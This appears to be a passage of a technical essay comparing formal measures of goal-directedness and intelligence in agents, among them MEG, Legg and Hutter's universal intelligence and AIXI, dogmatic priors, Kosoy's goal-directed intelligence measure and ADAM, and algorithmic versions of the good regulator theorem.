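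The experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the edge that leads to it and a wind that sometimes blows the system towards the cliff. As the system's moves became more random, its score fell towards zero. In a second experiment, the policy was always optimal but the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, because more policies do well on an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing it. When the algorithm searched for a utility function itself, the score stayed high. The optimal policy went to the nearest square of the goal region, so a narrower goal that rewarded only the nearest squares predicted the policy better than the true goal did.

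One theorem shows how far into the future an observer has to look. If a system's decisions affect a distant target only through certain intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. A system that pursues a goal for next week by affecting the state of the world tomorrow must therefore also look goal-directed towards tomorrow's state.

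To calculate MEG, one must choose which variables are the decisions and which are the possible targets. If the mouse cares about an unmeasured variable, its score may be misleadingly low, so a low score shows only a lack of evidence for goal-directedness. Recording a variable in finer detail can also change the score. The calculation requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment, not just a record of past behaviour, because the expected utilities depend on what would have happened after other actions. It may be intractable for large problems, and when a neural network is used as the class of utility functions, the algorithm finds only a lower bound on MEG.

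The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two policies can agree everywhere except in the starting position, where one goes left and the other goes right. If the left half of the world contains something to pursue and the right half doesn't, the two policies can get very different scores.

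## Intelligence as success weighted by the simplicity of the environment

A policy's score in a single environment depends on accidents, such as where the policy starts. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoid this by scoring a policy across every computable environment and giving simpler environments more weight. They supply the goal, as a reward, and measure how well the policy achieves it, rather than asking whether a system is an agent or whether a goal explains its behaviour.

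Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. With each observation, the environment sends a reward between 0 and 1. Because the reward is part of the environment, a room that rewards warmth and the same room rewarding cold are two different environments. The total reward over a history must not exceed 1. They prefer this condition to discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, because the rate would be a free parameter. At a rate of 0.95 per step, for example, an agent effectively looks only about 20 steps ahead.

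Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. The *universal intelligence* of π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments. An environment may behave randomly, provided that a program can compute its probabilities.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, but its fifth value is 58. Under these weights, a policy that bets on 10 in such cases does better on average.

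Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. They are an ordinary room, a room with a reversed heater, and a room whose heater reverses on a complicated timetable. Each pays for keeping the temperature near a target. One policy is the ordinary thermostat. The other is a thermostat that learns which output brings warmth, and it loses a little reward while it is learning. With made-up rewards, the scores are:

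| Environment | Weight | Ordinary thermostat | Learning thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room (2 bits) | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Reversed heater (5 bits) | 1/32 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Heater on a timetable (10 bits) | 1/1,024 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Score** | | **0.2505** | **0.2538** |

The learning thermostat scores slightly higher than the ordinary one. If the reversed heater took 6 bits to describe instead of 5, the learning thermostat would score 0.2397 and the ordinary thermostat would score higher.

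Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to the chess computer Deep Blue. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is only one environment, and its complexity gives it a small weight. Deep Blue is useless in almost every other environment, so they rank it below a crude learner that records which action has produced the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. A learner that remembers two steps ranks higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. Planning helps, for example, in their environment where an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to climb.

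### AIXI

The *universal mixture* ξ is the weighted average of all environments, with weights 2^−K(μ). The expected reward in a mixture is the weighted average of the expected rewards in its parts, so Υ(π) is π's expected reward in ξ. The policy with the highest score is therefore the optimal policy in ξ, which is Hutter's AIXI. After each observation, AIXI updates the weights of all environments by Bayes' rule. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

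Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI ranking first isn't independent evidence for the measure.

No program can compute AIXI, because its weights depend on K, which is uncomputable. Even if the weights were known, averaging over all environments and futures would be infeasible in practice. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. They discount future rewards, so distant ones add little to the score. If each step counts half as much as the one before, everything after the tenth step makes up 1/1,024 of the total. A finite table of AIXI's actions for the first ten steps, followed by any fixed action, then scores within 0.001 of AIXI. Such a table exists for every number of steps, though no single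 program can produce all of these tables.

This is the same case as Block's lookup table, and Legg and Hutter do not object to it. They say they do not care whether a high-scoring agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, since it succeeds in a huge range of environments either way.

### The dogmatic prior

In the toy example, one bit was enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be large.

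Their constructions rely on shifting weight between environments. Moving most of the weight in any universal mixture to a single environment gives another universal mixture, because every environment still has some weight. Some reference machine corresponds to the new mixture.

For the *dogmatic prior*, choose any computable policy π, for instance that of a thermostat stuck on *off*. Now define an environment ν as follows. As long as every action so far is the one that π prescribes, ν gives each observation and reward the same probability as the universal mixture ξ does. After the first deviation, it pays nothing for ever. Leike and Hutter call this state hell. The new mixture is

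ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

where ε is a small number. The weights of a universal mixture may sum to less than one, so this is allowed. With ε = 0.01, ν has 100 times the weight of ξ. As shares of the total, that is 0.990 for ν and 0.0099 for ξ.

Suppose AIXI uses ξ′ and has so far always output *off*. Every observation it has received was as probable under ν as under ξ. Bayes' rule shifts weight between hypotheses only when they assign different probabilities to the observations, so the shares are still 0.990 and 0.0099, even after a million steps. AIXI can learn whether hell exists only by switching the heater on.

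Suppose that staying *off* has an expected value of 0.2 under ξ. It has the same value under ν, because ξ and ν agree as long as AIXI obeys, so AIXI values *off* at 0.2 or more. If AIXI heats, it gets nothing with probability 0.990 and at most 1 otherwise, so heating has a value of at most 0.0099. AIXI therefore stays *off*, even if heating the real room would bring the full reward at every step.

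AIXI disobeys π only if it expects almost no reward from obeying, since it then has little to lose. Leike and Hutter choose ε small enough that this can't happen within the first k steps, and k large enough that later rewards hardly count. AIXI's expected reward is then within any chosen margin of π's in every environment.

Even AIXI can score poorly on the original measure of intelligence. If a computable policy π scores near the minimum, an AIXI that is dogmatic about π does too.

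The weights can also be chosen to give an ordinary AIXI a low score. Suppose AIXI's first action is *heat*, and 99 per cent of the weight is on an environment that never gives any reward if the first action is *heat* and gives the full reward for ever if it is *off*. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while the thermostat stuck on *off* scores at least 0.99.

Every computable policy π comes close to the maximum on some machine, because no policy can do much better than π if the measure uses a mixture that is dogmatic about π. That policy may still earn little reward, since the maximum on that machine may be low.

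AIXI can also do badly in ordinary environments. Suppose it gets a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI will be right a third of the time, while guessing by coin toss would be right half the time. An agent that cares only about the next reward would avoid this, because a threat about future rewards cannot deter it.

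Leike and Hutter's second construction, the *indifference prior*, makes all actions equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. On this machine, each program begins with a mask containing one bit for each step of the agent's life. Where the bit is 1, the program swaps the two actions before the environment responds. With a lifetime of ten steps, there are 1,024 masks with equal weight. For every environment in which *heat* helps at a given step, there is an equally weighted copy in which *off* helps instead. So AIXI's expected reward no longer depends on its actions, and every policy is optimal. The construction is less robust than the dogmatic prior because it stops working if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

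Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, call universal AI the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence and describe it as theoretically well understood. This is true once someone has chosen a universal Turing machine, but Leike and Hutter's 2015 results show that different choices lead to very different endpoints.

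### Why the invariance theorem does not help

By the invariance theorem, changing the machine multiplies the weights by at most a constant factor, whose effect becomes negligible over a long run of predictions. Someone who only predicts sees the next bit regardless of the prediction, so a hypothesis that predicts badly soon loses its weight.

An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. If its initial weights keep it from trying an action, it gets no evidence that could correct them. The score Υ is a sum that uses the initial weights, so there is no long run in which a constant factor could become negligible.

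The constant needn't be large. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run any program for the original machine with seven extra bits. A translator in the other direction must include a description of the original machine, π and ε, which is short if π is as simple as "always *off*".

### Looking for a natural machine

One could object that nobody would choose the contrived machines in these proofs. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural and hope that their results will guide the search for a natural one. The definition could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

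In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid any such choice. He considered a process that moves at random from machine to machine and is more likely to move to a machine that the current one can imitate with a short program. If the share of time spent at each machine settled in the long run, these shares would objectively measure how natural the machines are. Müller found that no stable distribution exists.

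*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (August 2026) argues that if some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, that class must not allow arbitrary weights on machines or mixtures. The dogmatic prior depends on that freedom. This condition rules out some answers to the question of which machine to use, but it does not select one.

One could instead accept only results that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as normal practice in algorithmic information theory and adopts it for its own predictions. This standard is too strict for universal intelligence, because it rules out every comparison between two deterministic policies that ever act differently after the same history. Leike and Hutter show that for any two such policies, some environment replays that history and then rewards the first policy's action for ever and punishes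 the second's. A machine that puts nearly all the weight on this environment ranks the first policy higher, and a machine that puts it on the opposite environment ranks the second higher.

A weaker claim for AIXI is that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The same construction shows that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this does not set AIXI apart.

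Others simply fix a machine. Meulemans and colleagues, for example, assume a single canonical one throughout most of their theory.

### Adding exploration

The dogmatic prior works by preventing experiments, so one remedy is to make the agent experiment. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) is a Bayesian agent with additional exploration. For any choice of reference machine and in every computable environment, the average gap between its expected reward and the best possible expected reward shrinks to zero over time.

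Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right goal. To reach it, BayesExp has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position, so an agent that has done permanent damage may still meet it.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent explores by temporarily handing control to a mentor. In the first T steps, the expected number of steps spent on such exploration grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 14 per cent of the first million steps and 2 per cent of the first billion. The agent also defers to a mentor for safety, but only for a fixed number of steps in total. Relying on a mentor makes exploration less reckless, provided a competent one is available.

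Exploration improves the agent, but Υ still depends on the choice of reference machine. That choice can be rigged to give an agent a low score for exploring as easily as for any other behaviour.

### Testing on sampled programs

The choice of machine may also matter little in practice. Legg and Veness (2011) built a test to check this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Their reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They generated programs by drawing symbols at random and ran each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so a plain average of the rewards already includes the simplicity weights, and there is no need to compute K.

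On each turn, the program read the agent's recent actions and wrote a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. They ran every program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

They tested six kinds of agent, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each. After 100,000 steps per program, the agents ranked as expected. From lowest to highest score, they were the random agent, an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation), and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. However, MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not come first in shorter runs. Its score rose when it did more planning.

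The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of reward and observation. They acknowledged that these are small changes to one machine and called their result a single data point. The result suggests that an ordinary machine gives sensible rankings for ordinary agents. This is compatible with Leike and Hutter's later theorems, which concern machines designed to mislead.

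Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a very different kind of machine, a large language model. A program is a prompt in English, and its length in bits is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the prompt after seeing the problem. He adds to this length the logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses to run the prompt. The problems are sequences to continue, as in his C-test of 1998, and a problem's difficulty is the lowest total found for a prompt that makes the model produce the right continuation.

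He accepts a sequence only if no other rule of similar complexity continues it differently. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails, because "the nth letter n times" continues it with c, while "one a, then each later letter twice" continues it with d. This requirement keeps the answer the same under small changes of machine, since changing the rules' complexity by a few bits will not make a rule with a different continuation the simplest.

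Hernández-Orallo tried three reference models and tested twelve language models on the resulting problems. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, 51 problems passed every check, and the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79. The difficulty scale depended on the reference model. The estimated difficulty at which GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls to one third was 190 bits with Qwen3-14B, 178 with Phi-4 and 283 with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The 283-bit estimate is well beyond the hardest problem in the Qwen3-8B set. The models' ranking by this threshold varied less than the threshold itself. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with all three references and two small open models came last, while some models in between changed places.

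He claims only to have partly solved the problem of subjectivity. The three reference models learned from similar text, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that very different machines would agree. His sequences also don't respond to what the test-taker does, so the problem of a dogmatic prior keeping an agent from trying other actions can't arise. Still, an English-based reference machine is a reasonable choice for a test that people want to interpret, and he states the choice openly.

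### How much the simple environments count

Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but Alexander (2019) says in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. A policy could therefore fail in nearly every complicated environment and still get a high score. This objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a reference machine.

The figure of 100 is uncertain. A single environment of 101 bits has a negligible weight of 2^−101, but there may be so many of them that their combined weight is not negligible. All the weights sum to at most one, so the environments beyond some length must have a negligible total weight, but that length depends on the machine. In Legg and Veness's sample, programs of 20 symbols or more still had a significant share of the probability. The objection still applies to any single complex task. If the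 rules of chess take 1,000 bits, perfect chess adds at most 2^−1000 to the score.

Alexander's alternative treats each environment as a voter that chooses whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or a tie. Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules for combining voters' rankings when there are finitely many voters and three options. It shows that if a rule follows unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two, then one voter, the dictator, decides everything. With infinitely many voters, some rules meet both conditions without a dictator. Each corresponds to a *free ultrafilter*, a consistent way of deciding which sets of environments are large enough to win a vote.

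Under Alexander's rule, no finite set of environments can affect the ranking of two agents. There are only finitely many environments of up to 100 bits, so they have no influence at all, the opposite extreme from Legg and Hutter's score. The rule is also unusable in practice, because logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one. Different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently, so the rule replaces the arbitrary choice of a machine with an arbitrary choice of an ultrafilter. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different choices may measure different kinds of intelligence.

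Two papers from 2025 drop the simplicity weights in other ways. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them. *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, which relates intelligence to energy use, calls Υ practically uncomputable and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. That sum is computable, but it depends on the choice of tasks and their weights.

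## Goal-directedness as the gap between a policy and its goal

Legg and Hutter's score requires someone to supply a reward, and it depends heavily on the reference machine. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, has proposed measuring how much more complex a successful policy has to be than the goal it serves. Her measure needs no fixed reward and, by her account, depends on the reference machine only up to a constant. Under another proposal from around the same time, goal-directed policies are unusually simple, which seems to contradict hers.

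### Short policies in large environments

Michele Campolo proposed simplicity as a sign of goal-directedness in *Goals and short descriptions* (2020). The post is more a sketch than a theory, since it belongs to a series that adamShimi (2020), in *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, describes as being for posts that are not fully polished.

Campolo starts from an example by Rohin Shah, in which two programs play noughts and crosses equally well. One searches through continuations of the game, and the other looks up its moves in a table. If the winning condition changed, the search program would still win, while the lookup program would keep playing by the old rules. As long as the game stays the same, both programs compute the same policy, so Kolmogorov complexity cannot distinguish them. Campolo therefore looks at the *design*, a rule that takes a description of the environment and returns a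 policy for it.

Suppose a system can move in four directions in a maze of 10,000 squares. A table with a move for each square takes two bits per square, or 20,000 bits, and most such tables have no shorter description. But if the system learns its moves from a reward of 1 at the exit and a small negative reward on all the other squares, a program that is given a map of the maze can produce the policy with only a learning procedure and a rule for recognising the exit. If these take 1,000 bits, the program is a twentieth as long as the table. In a maze of a million squares, the table takes two million bits and the program still takes 1,000. In a maze of 100 squares, the table takes only 200 bits, so the comparison is informative only for large environments.

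The program receives the map as input, and the map doesn't count toward the program's length. If the walls follow no pattern, describing the map may take a bit or two per square, and without the map the policy could be nearly as complex as a table of moves. "It wants to reach the exit" is a short description of what the system does across many mazes, but it doesn't specify the moves in a particular maze.

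Every policy is optimal for some contrived reward function, so Campolo's criterion also has to limit the complexity of the rewards. If the rewards vary from square to square without a pattern, listing them takes about as many bits as listing the moves.

A short description doesn't show how hard a system pursues its goal. A *quantilizer* ranks its options as an optimiser would, but picks at random from the best few per cent. Describing it takes only one more number than describing the optimiser, the size of that share. Campolo regards the two as having roughly the same goal, which the quantilizer pursues less directly. Campolo also points out that compression makes errors spread. If the rule for the exit picks out the wrong square, the system may go the wrong way throughout the maze, whereas an error in one row of a table affects only one square.

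Shah objected that low complexity is not sufficient, because he would not call a policy that always takes the same action goal-directed, even though it is extremely simple. The thermostat stuck on *heat* has such a policy. Campolo agreed, but answered that such a system does nothing to make sure it can still take its action if something goes wrong. One could call the action its goal, but the system would be bad at pursuing it. Another reader suggested that such a goal is too local, because it concerns only the system's own output. Both replies are reasonable, but they add robustness and locality as new conditions, which do not follow from the length of a description.

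In the discussion under *Goals and short descriptions*, one reader also raised a difficulty about computing time. The reader imagined a chess program like AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, with a 100-byte rule for recognising checkmate, a 50,000-byte training program and a billion-byte trained network. The Kolmogorov complexity of the trained player is at most about 50,000 bytes, because a single program can train the network and then run it, even if the training takes a year. Someone interested in the computation during a game would care about the billion bytes instead.

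### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy compares a policy with its goal, not with a table. In her definition, an observer attributes two things to a system. One is a utility function u, and the other is a *prior* ζ, which represents the system's initial beliefs about its environment. Let V(π) be the expected utility of policy π according to ζ, and let C be a measure of complexity, to be specified below. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are some ζ and u such that every policy π′ with V(π′) ≥ V(π) satisfies

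C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(u) + g

Here ζ₀ is a reference prior that gives simpler environments more weight. The penalty on the prior ζ is the relative entropy D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Suppose the prior takes 50 bits to describe, the utility function takes 100, and the simplest policy that does at least as well as the system's takes 400. The gap is 400 − 50 − 100 = 250, so the system has a goal-directed intelligence of at least 250. A contrived utility function that rewards exactly the system's own behaviour would take about 400 bits to describe, which leaves no gap even if the prior takes zero bits.

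The 400 bits are the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well as the system, which may not be the system's own policy. If the system's policy contains another 1,000 bits of behaviour that doesn't help with the goal, the gap for this goal is still 250 bits. If the system does so badly that a constant policy would do as well, the gap disappears.

The system's own policy is always among the candidates for the lowest C, so g can never exceed C(π). This bound answers Shah's counterexample, because a policy that always takes the same action has a C of only a few bits and so can't have more than a few bits of goal-directed intelligence. A working thermostat scores little better, since its rule is about as simple as its goal. Kosoy notes that, with ζ and u fixed, g is essentially Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, applied to policies instead of outcomes.

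### Why description length alone seemed too weak

If C is plain description length, the definition seems to fail, because the phrase "the optimal policy for u and ζ" already describes an optimal policy and is hardly longer than the descriptions of u and ζ.

Suppose a general planning program takes 200 bits. Combined with the 100-bit utility function and the 50-bit prior, it gives an optimal policy of 350 bits, so the gap is at most 200 bits. The same planner would work for a goal that is far harder to achieve, and the gap would again be at most 200 bits. The definition would then measure little more than the length of a planner on the chosen machine. The same kind of program limited the odds in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices.

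### Counting time and space

Kosoy's first repair was to charge for computation as well as description. She represents a policy as an automaton that reads inputs one at a time, updates its state and gives outputs, possibly at random. A circuit of logic gates carries out each step, and a program on a fixed universal machine prints the circuit. There are then five costs:

- the length of the program (description)
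- the size of the circuit (computation time)
- the depth of the circuit or the logarithm of the number of states, whichever is larger (computation space)
- the time the program takes to print the circuit (precomputation time)
- the memory it needs for this (precomputation space)

C is a weighted sum of the five resources, with the two times entering as logarithms. The weights set how much each resource counts. A brute-force search through all strings of n bits takes about 2^n steps, so with the logarithm it adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program.

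Kosoy likens precomputation to training a system and computation to running it afterwards. For the imaginary chess program, the year of training would count as precomputation time and the huge network as circuit size. The rule for checkmate would still need little of either.

The gap can now be large because achieving a goal may take much more work than checking whether someone has achieved it. Suppose a system receives the product of two large primes and its goal is to print them. Checking its answer only takes a multiplication, but nobody knows a fast way to find the primes. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit of complexity, so if the check takes a million steps and the fastest successful method takes 2^100, time adds about 20 bits to the complexity of the utility function and 100 bits to that of the policy.

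A contrived utility function still doesn't help, because evaluating it requires working out what the policy would do. This is an advantage over Orseau and colleagues' proposal to use the speed prior, which penalizes devices for computing time but not agents for the time they spend planning.

### A prior that no program can compute

Kosoy first thought that the definition had to account for computing resources, but later found that plain description length also works if ζ₀ is the universal prior. The universal prior is an uncomputable weighted mixture of computable hypotheses. If ζ is the universal prior itself, it counts as zero bits, yet no program can calculate expected utilities with it exactly. "The optimal policy for u and ζ" is therefore no longer a program, and the argument with the 200-bit planner fails.

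The optimal policy for these beliefs is AIXI, with u in place of the usual reward. Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to it. If none of them is exactly optimal, some have arbitrarily high goal-directed intelligence g. For any number k, there are only finitely many programs of up to k bits, so the best of them falls short of AIXI by some positive amount. Some computable policy comes closer than that, and only programs longer than k bits can do as well. That policy's g is therefore at least about k minus the complexity of u.

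Kosoy calls a policy *perfectly* goal-directed if g is infinite, meaning that no computable policy does as well for the chosen u and ζ. Such a policy must be optimal, since otherwise a computable approximation to an optimal policy would match it. It must also be uncomputable, because g cannot exceed the length of a program that computes the policy.

A reader of Kosoy's later work pointed out that this version gives modest scores to some very capable systems. One example is a program that approximates AIXI for some goal, with precision set by a number n. Even an astronomically large n can have a short description, for instance as a value of the fast-growing Ackermann function. If the planner takes 200 bits, the utility function 100 and the description of n another 10, the whole policy takes 310 bits. The gap for this goal is then at most 210 bits, however well the system pursues it. The reader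 argued, without a full proof, that attributing a different goal to the system would not usually raise the score much.

Kosoy agreed that this is a real problem. She regards the version with plain description length as a toy model and expects a realistic one to penalize computation, which would take into account the enormous running time of such a program.

### The wrapper objection

A critic argued that the gap could never be large, because C(π) could never be much larger than C(u). A short piece of code, called a *wrapper*, can turn any deterministic policy into its contrived reward function, and the critic claimed that any way of compressing the reward function would also compress the policy.

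Kosoy replied that this holds for the contrived reward function but not for others. The definition requires only that *some* utility function and prior give a large gap. In the earlier example, the contrived function leaves no gap, but the 100-bit utility function with the 50-bit prior still gives a gap of 250. If the contrived function is the best explanation available, g is about zero and the policy counts as unintelligent.

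The critic's wrapper turns policies into goals. The real threat to the definition would be a general planner, a wrapper that turned every goal into its optimal policy while adding only a small, fixed amount of complexity. The simplest successful policy could then never be much more complex than the goal and the prior combined. Kosoy's repairs make such a planner either complex or impossible.

### Simple compared with a table, complex compared with a goal

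Campolo calls a policy simple when it is much shorter than a lookup table for the same environment. Kosoy calls it intelligent when even the cheapest policy that does as well is much more complex than the goal and the prior together. A policy can meet both conditions if its complexity lies between that of its goal and that of a table. For an environment with a million situations and four possible moves, the figures might be as follows, in bits:

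| Policy | Lookup table | Cheapest policy that does as well | Goal and prior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same move | 2,000,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A random move for each situation | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Skilled pursuit of a simple goal | 2,000,000 | 400 | 150 | 250 |

The constant policy is simple by Campolo's standard but has no gap between policy and goal. The random policy fails both tests, assuming no goal simpler than the policy itself accounts for its moves.

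The two scales don't match exactly. Campolo uses plain description length and doesn't count the description of the environment, while Kosoy either counts computation or uses an uncomputable prior. For example, the chess program's year of training adds nothing to Campolo's measure but counts towards Kosoy's.

### A later version

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) contains a revised definition, the *algorithmic descriptive agency measure* or ADAM. Instead of an arbitrary prior, the observer attributes a universal machine M to the system, and the universal prior of that machine serves as the system's beliefs. The score is

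g(π) = max [ min K(π′) − K(u, M) ]

The maximum is over all computable utility functions u and universal machines M. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π under u and M. K(u, M) is the length of the shortest program on a fixed reference machine that describes both u and M.

This change seems to close a loophole. In the earlier definition, D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) penalises a prior for giving environments less weight than ζ₀ does, but not for giving one of them much more. It therefore seems possible to cheat by hiding the policy in the prior, though Kosoy had said nobody could. Take a meaningless pattern of 400 outputs, and an environment that gives a reward only to systems that complete the pattern. Let ζ put 99 per cent of its weight on this environment and spread the rest as ζ₀ does. Every environment keeps at least a hundredth of its weight in ζ₀, so the penalty is at most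 log 100, or about seven bits. If later rewards count nearly as much as early ones, any policy that does as well as the pattern must contain it, which takes about 400 bits, so the meaningless pattern would have a large gap. In ADAM, a machine M that favours this environment has to contain the pattern too, so K(u, M) is about 400 bits and the gap disappears.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists several properties of ADAM without proof, describing them as easy to check. One is that a computable policy's score is at most about its complexity, because the policy is among the candidates for the minimum. Another is that AIXI has an infinite score. The second claim needs a qualification, since Kosoy notes elsewhere that AIXI is computable on some reference machines, and a computable policy can't have an infinite score.

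The most important property is that the choice of reference machine changes the score by at most a constant. If a new machine changes every complexity by at most c bits, the difference between K(π′) and K(u, M) changes by at most 2c. The expected utilities stay the same, because they depend on M and not on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter's measure lacks this guarantee, and Leike and Hutter call it entirely subjective. In that measure, a strange machine changes the weights of the environments without any penalty. An observer who uses ADAM may also attribute a strange machine to a system, but is penalized for the length of its description.

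The constant can still be large. If c is 5,000 bits, a score of 250 on one machine could be zero on another, so small scores mean little. Whether a score is infinite does not depend on the reference machine.

It remains a conjecture that goal-directed intelligence rarely arises by chance. A short program without access to randomness can't produce a policy with a high score, because the score is at most about the length of the program. But coin tosses easily produce policies complex enough for this limit to allow a very high score. Kosoy expects most such policies to score low anyway. For her earlier, computation-based measure, she conjectured that the average score of policies drawn from a random process is at most proportional to the complexity of that process. For the version with plain description length, she thought one could prove the weaker claim that very high scores are very improbable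 for any computable random process.

She also believes that raising the price of computing resources can lower a score by at most a constant. If so, a system that counts as very intelligent where computation is cheap would still count as very intelligent where computation is expensive.

It is also unclear how high small systems can score. The thermostat's automaton has two states and two possible inputs, so describing it takes one bit for each of its four transitions and one bit for each of its two outputs. Its score can therefore be at most six bits plus a constant. An automaton with n states and k inputs has nk transitions of about log n bits each, so the limit grows roughly as nk log n. Kosoy leaves open whether any automata come close to this limit. She also lists several variants of ADAM and doesn't know whether they all give the same scores up to a constant.

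## The agent as something that makes its world simpler to describe

Control can also show in an agent's surroundings. Suppose someone logs the temperature of an unheated room every hour, in whole degrees. If the weather is erratic, the log is about as patternless as a record of coin tosses. With a thermostat and a strong heater, every entry is 20, and a few bits describe the whole log. Some theorists identify regulation by this kind of simplification, and argue that a system that achieves it must contain a model of what it regulates.

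### The good regulator theorem

The claim about models comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby wrote that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setting, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcomes (the average number of bits needed to report one) as low as possible and is no more complicated than necessary.

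Suppose a room is cold or warm with equal probability. Heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone both lead to 20°. Leaving a cold room alone leads to 15°, and heating a warm one leads to 25°. A working thermostat always gets 20°, so the entropy of the final temperature is zero. One that decides whether to heat by tossing a coin gets 20° half the time and each of the other temperatures a quarter of the time, for an entropy of 1.5 bits.

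The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators give one fixed response to each state. If a regulator's responses to the same state led to two different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. So all of a best regulator's responses to a given state lead to the same outcome, and one of them is enough. Conant and Ashby call the resulting function from states to responses a model.

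Ruffini (2026), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, cites the mathematician John Baez for the main criticisms, which are that the definitions of "model" and "good" are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish the famous claim. One problem is that the function may be constant. Suppose the thermostat can also open all the windows, which brings any room to 5°. If it always does this, the outcome again has zero entropy, so this counts as good regulation, even though the "model" assigns the same response to both states. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a room always at 5° from one always at 20°.

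Control theory has a more rigorous result, the *internal model principle*. Under certain assumptions, chiefly that the system is linear, a controller can perfectly cancel every disturbance of a given class only if it contains a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. An ordinary on/off thermostat can't perfectly cancel even a constant disturbance, since the temperature keeps cycling around the target.

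### World and regulator as coupled programs

Ruffini wants a version that needs neither linearity nor probabilities for the disturbances. He describes the world W and the regulator R as two deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps. An observer compares the world's output x in this run with its output y when the regulator is off, meaning that its signal is 0 at every step. The *gap* is the difference in complexity:

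Δ = K(y) − K(x)

R is a *good algorithmic regulator* if Δ is positive. All complexities take N as free extra input.

In the room example, W has to contain the weather because the programs are deterministic. Suppose the unheated room is at either 5° or 12° each hour for 1,000 hours, in no pattern. The log with the thermostat off then has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. If the log with the thermostat on takes 20 bits to describe, the gap is about 980 bits. No algorithm computes K, so in practice Ruffini suggests compressing both logs with the same program and subtracting the compressed lengths.

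Ruffini says that the regulator R contains a model of the world W if the shared information of the two programs, written M(W:R), exceeds zero by more than the usual logarithmic error terms. The regulator then makes the world simpler to describe, but it need not contain a working copy of the world. Ruffini holds that even a simple thermostat has a model in this sense, because its rule reflects that heating raises the temperature and that rooms respond slowly.

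### The theorem

The main theorem bounds the *posterior weight* of a world-regulator pair, which is its probability under the universal prior after someone has seen the on output x. For some constant C,

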